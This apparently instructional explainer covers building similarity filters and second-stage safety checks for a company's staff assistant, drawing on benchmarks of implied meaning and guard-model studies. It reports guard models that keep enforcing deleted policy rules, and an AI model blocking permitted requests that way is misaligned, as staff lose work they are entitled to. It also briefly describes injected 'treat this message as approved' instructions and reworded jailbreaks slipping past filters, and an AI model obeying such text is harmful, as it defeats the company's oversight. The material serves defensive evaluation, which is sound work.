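Linguists call a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating it an implicature. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of implied meaning, gives an example in which one colleague asks another whether they have made dinner plans. The other replies, "I have reservations at the new French place", meaning yes. Requests can also be implied. In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024), a person who wants the heating turned up says "It's cold in here".

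A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Sam quit smoking" takes for granted that Sam used to smoke, and so does the question "Did Sam quit smoking?" An employee might ask, "Did the client list I sent to Priya's firm open properly?" That question is about a file, but it takes for granted that customer records have already left the company.

### Average scores on implied meaning

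Sun and colleagues tested 14 encoders on seven datasets. Three come from PUB and cover implicature, presupposition and reference (what a word like "here" points to). The others cover attitudes to American politicians, implicit hate speech, social bias in online posts and the political leaning of news articles. The baseline was a "bag of tokens", which records the tokens in a text but not their order or meaning.

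| Accuracy | All seven datasets | Implicature | Implicit hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.8% | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Bag of tokens | 62.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Eight encoder-only models | 64.8–69.8% | 61.7–72.1% | 59.5–64.2% |
| Three encoders built on large language models | 73.5–75.2% | 73.4–80.3% | 61.4–65.6% |
| Jasper, which also handles images | 72.9% | 73.3% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's two encoders | 71.5–75.0% | 71.3–76.0% | 66.2–67.1% |

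The best encoder beat the baseline by 13 points overall but by only 7.5 points on implicit hate speech, where one encoder scored slightly below the baseline. Sun and colleagues conclude that even leading encoders capture little implied meaning beyond what can be inferred from shared words.

### The results that resemble a filter

These averages combine results from two very different methods. For nine of PUB's 14 tasks and all the data on attitudes, hate speech and bias, Sun and colleagues followed MTEB's procedures, which rely on labelled examples. The hate speech figures of 59.6% and 67.1% are therefore for trained classifiers, and a filter with only definitions would probably do worse.

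Labels helped the baseline too, because a classifier can learn which words tend to go with which answer. Some of the trained results are also weak evidence about the encoders. On one presupposition task, nine of the 14 encoders scored exactly 85.2%, which suggests their classifiers gave the same answer every time.

The appendix lists five PUB tasks that used zero-shot similarity. The encoder embeds a sentence or conversation and each possible answer separately, then picks the answer with the highest similarity. An embedding filter compares a request with its definitions in the same way.

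| Encoder | Implied meaning of a reply | Figurative sentence | Same, with helpful hint | Same, with contrasting hint | What a word stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (approximate) | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Bag of tokens | 29.3% | 50.4% | 74.7% | 32.7% | 31.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 35.4% | 59.9% | 78.6% | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| BGE-large | 43.0% | 75.3% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 48.1% |
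| text-embedding-3-small | 56.0% | 79.3% | 89.9% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 50.8% | 83.9% | 91.8% | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 47.5% | 88.6% | 94.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% |

On average over the five tasks, the bag of tokens scored 44%, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 51% and Linq-Embed-Mistral scored 72%. The best encoders beat simple word matching by much more on these tasks than in Sun and colleagues' overall averages, so those averages understate how much a strong encoder helps in a zero-shot setting.

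The test in the first column is the closest to matching an implied request. The encoder matches a conversation to one of four statements of what the last reply implies. No encoder scored above 56%, even though one of the four statements was always correct, whereas a request to a filter may match none of its definitions.

Shared words still strongly affect the result, as the scores with hints show. In the three middle columns, the encoder chooses between a plain-language version of a figurative sentence and a statement that contradicts it. The helpful hint explains why the right answer is right, and the contrasting hint explains why the wrong answer is wrong. A careful reader could use either, but the encoder embeds the hint together with the sentence, which moves the embedding towards whichever answer shares the hint's words. Linq-Embed-Mistral's score fell from 88.6% without a hint to 61.4%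 with the contrasting hint, even though that hint was true.

### Why the failures are uneven

Sun and colleagues blame the training data. They cite the search and entailment pairs described earlier, training that encodes the same sentence twice with random noise, which teaches an encoder to ignore small changes in form, and human similarity ratings that mostly reward paraphrase. None of this does much to teach an encoder to place "It's cold in here" near a request for heating. They also suspect that the contrastive training used to turn a language model into an encoder loses some of the model's ability to draw inferences.

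They add that encoders do better when an implied meaning regularly occurs with particular words or phrases, and worse when it depends on the situation or the speaker. "I was wondering if you could send me the list" is indirect, but so common that an encoder has probably learned to treat it as a request. The remark about Priya contains no such stock phrase. A test made up of polite questions would therefore overestimate a filter's recall on hints.

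Some researchers would leave the work of inferring unstated meaning to language models and keep encoders general and light on compute. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this view but reply that encoders often decide which texts a later model receives. Their objection is serious for a filter that sends only high-scoring requests to a language model, but not for one in which a language model reads every request.

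### Do language models recognise what encoders miss?

In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) tested both systems on a task much like matching texts to definitions. They collected 72,122 tweets about an armed conflict and wrote 281 descriptions of attitudes that some tweets imply without stating, such as mockery of people who treat distant fighting as entertainment. For each description, they counted how many of the matching tweets each system ranked in its top ten.

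The best encoder, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked 9% of them there, and the language model GPT-5.2 ranked 35% there. GPT-5.2's task was easier because it ranked a smaller pool of candidates, to which Tchuindjo and colleagues had added any missing matches. But it still did far better when both systems ranked pools of the same size. So the tweets contained the relevant meaning, but the encoder's similarity scores did not reflect it.

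These figures exaggerate the problem for a filter in one respect, because a tweet that openly expressed the described attitude counted as a mistake, whereas a filter should flag both open and implied requests. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, which was similar when the task was to find chatbot conversations with a particular kind of failure. On that task, Gemini ranked 7% of the matching conversations in its top ten and GPT-5.2 ranked 30%.

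When GPT-5.2 rewrote each description to suit a search engine, Gemini's top ten results included slightly more of the matching tweets (11%), but its top 100 included fewer (36%, down from 43%). An administrator therefore can't expect to fix poor recall on implied requests just by asking a language model for a better definition.

A small joint scorer may not be enough either. Mannekote and colleagues tested whether models could identify the device a request referred to, or recognise that the request was ambiguous, using requests such as "I usually watch Netflix on this device, can we play the song there?" A small entailment model given no examples was right 35% of the time, and GPT-4 given three examples was right 84% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the gap is more useful than the scores themselves.

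Newer language models still have some trouble with indirect wording. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants as hints, stated needs or observations, keeping the same names, numbers and expected outcome. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra fell by 3.2 points on questions about emails. On two tests that required actions, its success rate fell by 10.7 and 22.4 points, mostly because it left out required actions. Holding back may be reasonable when it is unclear whether the user has requested an action, so these losses don't show how often a model would misjudge a request's purpose if a filter used it to identify that purpose directly.

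In the same study, indirect wording lowered the share of questions for which the search system found the right email by only 1.8 points. The rewrites kept every name and detail, which is usually enough to find an email on the right subject, but they tended to lose the verb that expressed the request. That verb was still the main verb in at most 12.5% of the indirect versions, and it was missing from 16% to 40% of them, depending on the benchmark. A filter has to identify the requested action as well as the subject, so the same rewrites would probably reduce its accuracy more.

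Language models also struggle to find an implied fact among many texts. *ImpliRet* (2025) tested this with documents whose relevance depends on world knowledge, arithmetic or working out a date. The best search system scored 14.91 out of 100 for ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini, given 30 documents that included the right one, reached at most 55.54%. A language model in a filter has an easier task because it reads one request at a time.

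### What a better encoder can and cannot recover

A filter can miss a request with an unstated purpose for two reasons. The embedding may not capture a purpose that would be clear to a well-informed reader, or the text may not contain enough information for anyone to infer the purpose.

The remark about Priya is an example of lost information, as are many hateful posts that depend on public knowledge. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* that a classifier built on the encoder NV-Embed missed a tweet that makes sense only to someone who knows what the alt-right is. A better encoder might catch such a tweet, because it can learn public facts in training.

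Training the encoder on labelled posts can recover some lost information. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained a classifier while keeping the NV-Embed encoder frozen. Its macro F1 was 0.80 on tweets from the dataset used for training and 0.66 to 0.77 on three other datasets. Training the encoder too raised the score to 0.81 on the first dataset and 0.73 to 0.85 on the others, so most of the benefit was on unfamiliar data.

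Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, got less consistent gains by training an encoder to place each hateful post near a written statement of what it implies. When they trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another, macro F1 rose from 0.569 to 0.614, but another method that didn't use the written statements reached 0.652. On a third dataset, the two methods scored almost the same.

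A company could also have a language model write out the purpose of each request before the filter encodes it. Tchuindjo and colleagues tried something similar with maths problems, using Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each problem before any search arrived. These descriptions raised an encoder's ranking score from 0.098 to 0.138, while descriptions of the exact property being searched for raised it to 0.276. The model evidently has to be told what to look for. But a company that gives a language model both the request and the definitions could just ask it whether any definition applies and skip the embedding.

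None of these methods can recover information that isn't in the text. "Email the client list to Priya" is prohibited if Priya works at the reseller and permitted if she is a colleague. Given only this sentence, no encoder, language model or human reviewer can tell which case applies.

Suppose staff ask the assistant 200 times a year to email the client list to someone they identify only by first name, and in ten of those requests the recipient works elsewhere. The filter produces 19 false alarms for every correct flag if it flags all 200 requests, but misses all ten if it flags none.

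Safety researchers often find that a request's wording does not reveal its purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs questions, such as how to make fire without matches, with both a harmless and a malicious motive. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's instructions for grading a user's intent include a middle level for requests whose purpose is unclear. One example is a request for code to recover the user's own account when the same code could break into someone else's.

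The missing information has to come from another source. The staff directory shows where Priya works, and the recipient's email address may show it too, so the company can check the address when the assistant tries to send the email, however the request is worded. Earlier messages in the conversation may also reveal the purpose.

### The cost of broader definitions

An administrator who learns that the filter misses implied requests may be tempted to broaden its definitions. Suppose an employer's staff assistant must not give medical advice, and its filter uses the definition "The user wants medical advice about their own symptoms or treatment". The filter misses "I've had a headache every day since I started these tablets", which doesn't explicitly ask for advice, so the administrator changes the definition to "The user mentions a symptom, an illness or a medicine".

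The new definition matches the headache message, but it also matches "I've got a migraine, please move my three o'clock", "How many sick days do I have left?" and "Does our health plan cover physiotherapy?" because it describes a topic instead of an intent. This table uses invented counts for 10,000 staff requests, of which 50 ask for medical advice openly and 20 ask for it only implicitly.

| Definition | Open requests flagged | Implied requests flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
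|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants medical advice | 40 of 50 | 4 of 20 | 60 of 9,930 | 42% |
| Mentions a symptom, illness or medicine | 45 of 50 | 15 of 20 | 600 of 9,930 | 9% |

The broader definition catches 16 more prohibited requests but wrongly flags 540 more permitted ones, about 34 for each additional prohibited request caught. That might be acceptable if the filter only adds a line saying the assistant can't give medical advice, but not if it blocks the requests. Likewise, a definition of legal advice broad enough to match "My landlord still has my deposit and I moved out two months ago" may also match a question about whether the company's relocation allowance covers deposits.

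Research on hate speech suggests that such overlap is common. Muhamad and Sari note that hateful and harmless posts about the same group can lie close together in embedding space. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that their NV-Embed classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful, despite training on thousands of labelled tweets. A filter that relies on a definition naming only the topic has even less information for separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

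A narrower option is to list situations in which people tend to hint, such as "The user has felt unwell since starting a medicine", or real examples of implied requests. Each entry covers fewer cases than the broad definition, but it should match fewer messages about meetings and sick days.

### Building a test of implied requests

Test writers should be given a situation and only one restriction, that they may not ask for anything. A language model can produce further versions. Chen and colleagues had one model write six candidates for each request, each hinting in a different way, and had a second model check that they were still requests for the same information. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 120 of the rewritten requests, covering indirect wording and five other styles, and agreed in every case on whether the intent was the same.

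The team then has to separate the encoder's errors from requests whose purpose nobody could infer from the text. Reviewers should see only the text and write down what they think the writer wants before they see any definition. Mannekote and colleagues used a similar check, in which reviewers ticked every meaning they thought a request implied, and requests with more than one tick counted as ambiguous. If nearly all reviewers infer the prohibited purpose, the request belongs in the recall test. If they are split or see nothing wrong, the team should record it as a case that needs information from outside the text, because counting it as a miss would make every encoder look worse than it is.

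Reviewers may have information that an encoder doesn't, such as where Priya works, so at least one should come from outside the company. Mannekote and colleagues also asked how likely a six-year-old would be to make the connection, as a rough measure of how much background knowledge each request needs. A company could ask the same about a new employee and report recall separately for easy and difficult hints.

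Each implied request also needs a partner, which is a permitted request that shares most of its wording. The partner of the remark about Priya could be "Priya starts at our reseller on Monday and she has no idea where our office is or how to get here". The team counts how often the prohibited request scores higher against the definition than its partner. If the result is near 50%, the filter is responding only to the topic, and lowering the threshold would add false alarms about as fast as correct flags.

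## Adding a second check

When prohibited and permitted requests get similar scores, no threshold will separate them, so a company may want another system or a person to recheck some requests. It has four main options.

| Second check | What it adds | Main cost | Can categories change without training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scorer | Reads the request and definition together | One pass for each definition | Yes |
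| Language model that reads the policy | Applies exceptions and infers unstated purposes | Slower, especially if it writes out its reasoning | Yes, though some models keep enforcing deleted rules |
| Trained guard model | Uses what it learned from many labelled examples | Cheap per request, but expensive to label and train | No |
| Human review | Can look up facts that aren't in the request | Staff time and delay | Yes, with new instructions |

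### How the two checks combine

Suppose staff send a million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The company lowers its similarity threshold until the filter sends 90% of the prohibited requests and 20% of the permitted ones to a second check. The second check then receives 900 prohibited and 199,800 permitted requests, or 200,700 in total. If it has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate on these, it catches 720 prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1,998 permitted ones.

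The system's recall can't exceed the filter's, because the second check only receives requests the filter flags. If the filter flags 900 of 1,000 prohibited requests and the second check catches 80% of those, total recall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The filter's threshold should therefore be much lower than it would be if the filter blocked requests by itself. How low it can go depends mainly on how many requests the second check can handle.

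The company could instead run both checks on every request. If it blocks a request only when both checks flag it, it makes the same 720 correct and 1,998 wrong blocks but runs the second check five times as often. If it blocks a request when either check flags it, the filter no longer caps how many prohibited requests can be caught, but it needs a strict threshold again. The last row of the table assumes that the filter then catches 40% of prohibited requests and flags 0.1% of permitted ones, and that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

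| Arrangement | Second checks | Prohibited requests caught | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check only on what the filter sends | 200,700 | 720 | 1,998 |
| Second check alone, on everything | 1,000,000 | 800 | 9,990 |
| Both on everything, block if either flags | 1,000,000 | 880 | 10,979 |

The first arrangement costs little to run and causes few false alarms, while the last catches the most prohibited requests. A company could use the last for a single very serious category and the first for the rest.

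The table probably makes the first arrangement look more accurate than it is, because it uses the same 1% false positive rate in every row. The permitted requests the filter sends on are the ones that most resemble a definition, and a second check is likely to misclassify them more often than ordinary traffic. If half of the 9,990 false alarms in the second row came from these requests, the first arrangement would wrongly block 4,995 requests instead of 1,998. The team should therefore test the second check on requests the filter has actually sent it.

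### Joint scorers

A joint scorer is the smallest change to the system because it uses the same definitions and also returns a score. But it won't necessarily improve results. Only the largest reranker beat the best embedding models on intents in Aarab's benchmark, and the right definition may not be among the few that the filter passes on.

Shieldstral, from the company Mistral, is an open model of roughly this kind, trained specifically for safety policies. It reads a written policy together with the content and returns one score with no explanation. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it has 3 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and accepts new policies without retraining.

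### Language models that read the policy

A larger language model can also reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two downloadable models that do this, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle categories, where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier and can wait longer for an answer.

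Such a model can use information that would make an encoder less accurate. The company can store a longer text for each rule, alongside the encoder's short definition, and give it to the language model. For customer records, this text could explain that anonymised figures are allowed. The company can also give the model facts from outside the request, such as the staff directory's entry for Priya or the previous few messages.

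A request may contain instructions, such as "treat this message as approved", and a language model might obey them. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in the system instruction and the conversation in a separate, marked-off area that the model should treat only as evidence. This reduces the risk, but a company should still include requests like this in its tests.

Speed and price vary a lot with the design. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that chooses the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then classifies the text. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average. *GuardrailAgent* blocks prompts that closely match a stored jailbreak and has a language model examine the rest. It takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006 per prompt on average, mostly because it makes several calls to a commercial model. At that price, running the second check 200,700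 times, as in the example, would cost about $1,200, and running it a million times would cost $6,000.

### How accurately open models follow a written policy

Several other open models accept user-written rules. Feng and colleagues tested their own model, AdaGuard, against the earlier DynaGuard. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a model with a fast mode for clear cases and a slow mode that checks each rule in turn. *RePolicy* (2026) also lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1-8B as a model that accepts such rules, and *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's paper on its model, lists Nemotron-3.5-Safety.

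| Model | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Adapting to new policies | F1 94.1% | *Shieldstral* |
| Shieldstral | Adapting to new policies | F1 91.3% | *Shieldstral* |
| DynaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 80.1% correct | Feng and colleagues |
| AdaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 76.8% correct | Feng and colleagues |
| DynaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 64.1% correct | Feng and colleagues |
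| AdaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 89.5% correct | Feng and colleagues |
| SingGuard, slow mode | Rules changed at run time | 74% correct | *SingGuard* |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each do better on the test their own developers built. DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", and AdaptiveSafety mostly concerns the actions of AI agents, so neither test closely resembles filtering staff requests. The two models could easily rank differently on a company's own rules.

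Accuracy also doesn't show the false positive rate, which can be too high for many filters. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B caught 69% of violations with 88% precision, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the conversations that broke no rule. At that rate, the second check in the example would block about 18,000 permitted requests instead of 1,998.

Models make more mistakes when they have to apply many rules at once. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies in the same prompt and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right for every policy. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

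Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in more detail in *SafePyramid*, using 1,000 conversations and policies that averaged 16 to 33 rules. Models had to name every rule a conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and in 35.3% when some were exceptions or applied only under certain conditions. A filter's task is easier because it only has to detect whether a request breaks any rule, and these conversations typically broke five or more. Newer models may also do better.

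Checking one rule at a time can make a model more accurate. On the policies with exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right rules in 2.0% of cases when it read the whole policy, and in 42.3% when it judged each rule separately with the relevant context already arranged for it. GPT-5.5 also improved, from 35.3% to 51.5%. Checking every rule separately would be expensive, but a similarity filter can pick the few worth checking. The company should store each rule with its exceptions so that the model receives both.

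The system can then also fail by choosing the wrong rule, because the language model may correctly decide that a prohibited request doesn't break that rule and let the request through. Jev-Guard selected the right policy in 93.1% of cases.

A model may also follow the policy less closely than it seems to. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half the size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's training on policies may have taught it what violations usually look like, so that it flags them even when the current policy doesn't prohibit them.

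Such a model may therefore keep enforcing a rule after an administrator deletes it. The team can check for this by rerunning requests that the old rule blocked and confirming that they now get through. Another quick test is to change the order of the rules, which reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% in *LPG*.

### Trained guard models

Most guard models learned a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, and writing a new rule in the prompt does little to change those categories. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B the policies from DynaBench, it caught only 2% of the violations. A guard model is therefore a poor check for custom rules, such as a ban on sending a client list to a reseller, but it may be a good one for common categories such as fraud or threats of violence.

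*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares Iris, a new model of this type, with seven other open models. Iris gives a text 14 scores, one for each category of harm, in a single pass without generating any text. It was trained on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 scored by a larger model, far more than most companies could collect for their own rules.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that some of the models caught when they were allowed to flag at most 5% or 10% of safe ones. All the models in the table except Iris received the policy in their prompt.

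| Model | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% | Computation per text, relative to Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 88.6% | 1 |
| Shieldstral | 40.4% | 55.3% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.1% | 74.9% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 87.3% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 84.4% | 14.2 |

DeepSeek's recall drops by almost half between the two limits. Ovalle and colleagues explain that models that reason before answering tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. A small increase in the threshold can then discard many correct flags along with the wrong ones. A company can't count on correcting such a model's false positive rate later by adjusting the threshold, so it should choose a model whose ordinary verdicts already have an acceptable rate.

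This comparison probably favours Iris, because its developers built the benchmark around the categories it learned. They also ran the reasoning models at their highest effort, which didn't always give the best results. At low effort, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit, which cuts Iris's lead from 12.5 points to 8. Iris is limited to English.

Even Iris's result is much worse than the 80% recall and 1% false positive rate in the two-stage example. At 78.6% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the second check would catch 707 prohibited requests and wrongly block 9,990 permitted ones. The benchmark deliberately includes harmless requests that look suspicious, but the filter would also send many such requests to the second check. Most companies should therefore expect more false alarms than in the example, and should use a warning or human review for some flagged requests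 instead of blocking them all.

### Human review

A human reviewer can find out where Priya works, ask the employee what the email was for, notice that a rule makes no sense, and apply a new rule as soon as they have read it. But staff will wait only a second or two for an answer, which is too short for a person to do these things, so human review works best for alerts, appeals and actions that the company can delay.

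At one minute per request, reviewers would need 3,345 hours to read all 200,700 requests that the filter sends on, but only about 45 hours to read the 2,718 that an automatic second check flags. They would then remove most of the false alarms, but they couldn't recover any prohibited request that an earlier check had let through. To find those, they also need to read a small random sample of the requests that nothing flagged.

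Reviewers don't always agree with one another or with automatic labels. Ovalle and colleagues found that labels from a panel of language models matched the majority verdict of three people on 88% of requests. The people may have been wrong on some of the other 12%. For difficult categories, a company should have two people judge some of the same requests.

Feng and colleagues advise keeping human review for decisions with serious consequences. For example, a disciplinary case against an employee should never rest only on a similarity score and a language model's verdict.

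### Whether the second check withstands rewording

A second check helps less if it fails on the same requests as the filter. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guardrail models on 100 clearly unsafe prompts in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. On average, the models missed 7% of the original prompts, 17% when the important words contained typos, and 30% when the prompts' purpose was only implied.

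Guard models therefore have the same weaknesses as encoders, although their losses can't be compared directly because the tests used different requests. Subtler prompts would probably have produced more misses. But the guard models tested were mostly small and had come out by early 2025. Larger language models are much better than encoders at recognising implied meaning, so they are a more promising second check for implicit requests.

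A low miss rate on misspelled prompts can also be misleading. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts with a mixture of typos, but they wrongly flagged 10% to 50% of safe prompts with the same kind of typos, compared with 1% to 3% when the spelling was correct. Bad spelling itself seems to make these models more likely to flag a prompt, which would be unfair to people who are dyslexic or writing in a second language. Any spelling correction should come before both checks.

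Paraphrases can also change a guard model's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on paraphrases of AI models' replies, not of users' requests. They counted a flip when at least one paraphrase of a reply received a different label from the original. They calculated the flip rate separately for replies that the guard model had rated clearly unsafe, uncertain or clearly safe, then averaged the three rates. This average ranged from 28% to 51% across the six models.

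Clearly safe replies count for a third of the average, however many there are, and fewer than 1% of them changed label. The average therefore doesn't mean that rewording changed the label of a third or half of all replies. Among replies rated clearly unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that the model labelled safe. This figure is more worrying for a filter, although percentages like 50.00 and 75.00 suggest that this group was small.

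Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. For each set of paraphrases, they computed a target score, without human labels, and adjusted the model to move every paraphrase's score closer to it. Using the average score as the target made the models less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe". The target they designed usually leans towards the less safe scores in the set.

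After this training, the average flip rate fell to between 7% and 25%. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for five of the six models and fell by 0.1 points for the other. The improvement was less consistent for unfamiliar styles such as legal language or pirate talk. With the larger Granite Guardian model, flips among clearly unsafe replies fell from 20% to 17%, but flips among clearly safe ones rose from 19% to 27%. A company with an open guard model could repeat this training on paraphrases of its own requests, but would need to check both kinds of error afterwards.

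If both checks tend to miss the same kind of request, overall recall can hide the problem. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 prohibited requests in the two-stage example only hint at their purpose. The filter sends all 800 plain requests but only 100 of the implicit ones to the second check, which catches 680 of the plain requests and 40 of the implicit ones. Overall recall is still 72%, but it is 85% for plain requests and only 20% for implicit ones.

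Later layers can stop much of what a similarity check misses. In a test of *GuardrailAgent* with 1,440 reworded jailbreak prompts, 16.1% passed the similarity stage, 3.3% also passed the next check, and 1.4% succeeded against the model. The next check also read prompts that the similarity stage had cleared, so it could catch attacks that stage had missed. The similarity stage compared prompts with about 2,400 stored examples, so a filter with only a few written definitions might let more through.

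The company should repeat its tests with typos, paraphrases and implied requests on the combined system, and record which check missed each prohibited request. If the filter never passed a request on, the company has to adjust the filter, because a better second check won't help. If the second check cleared the request, the company should look at what that check received, since it may have been given the wrong rule or lacked a fact about the recipient.
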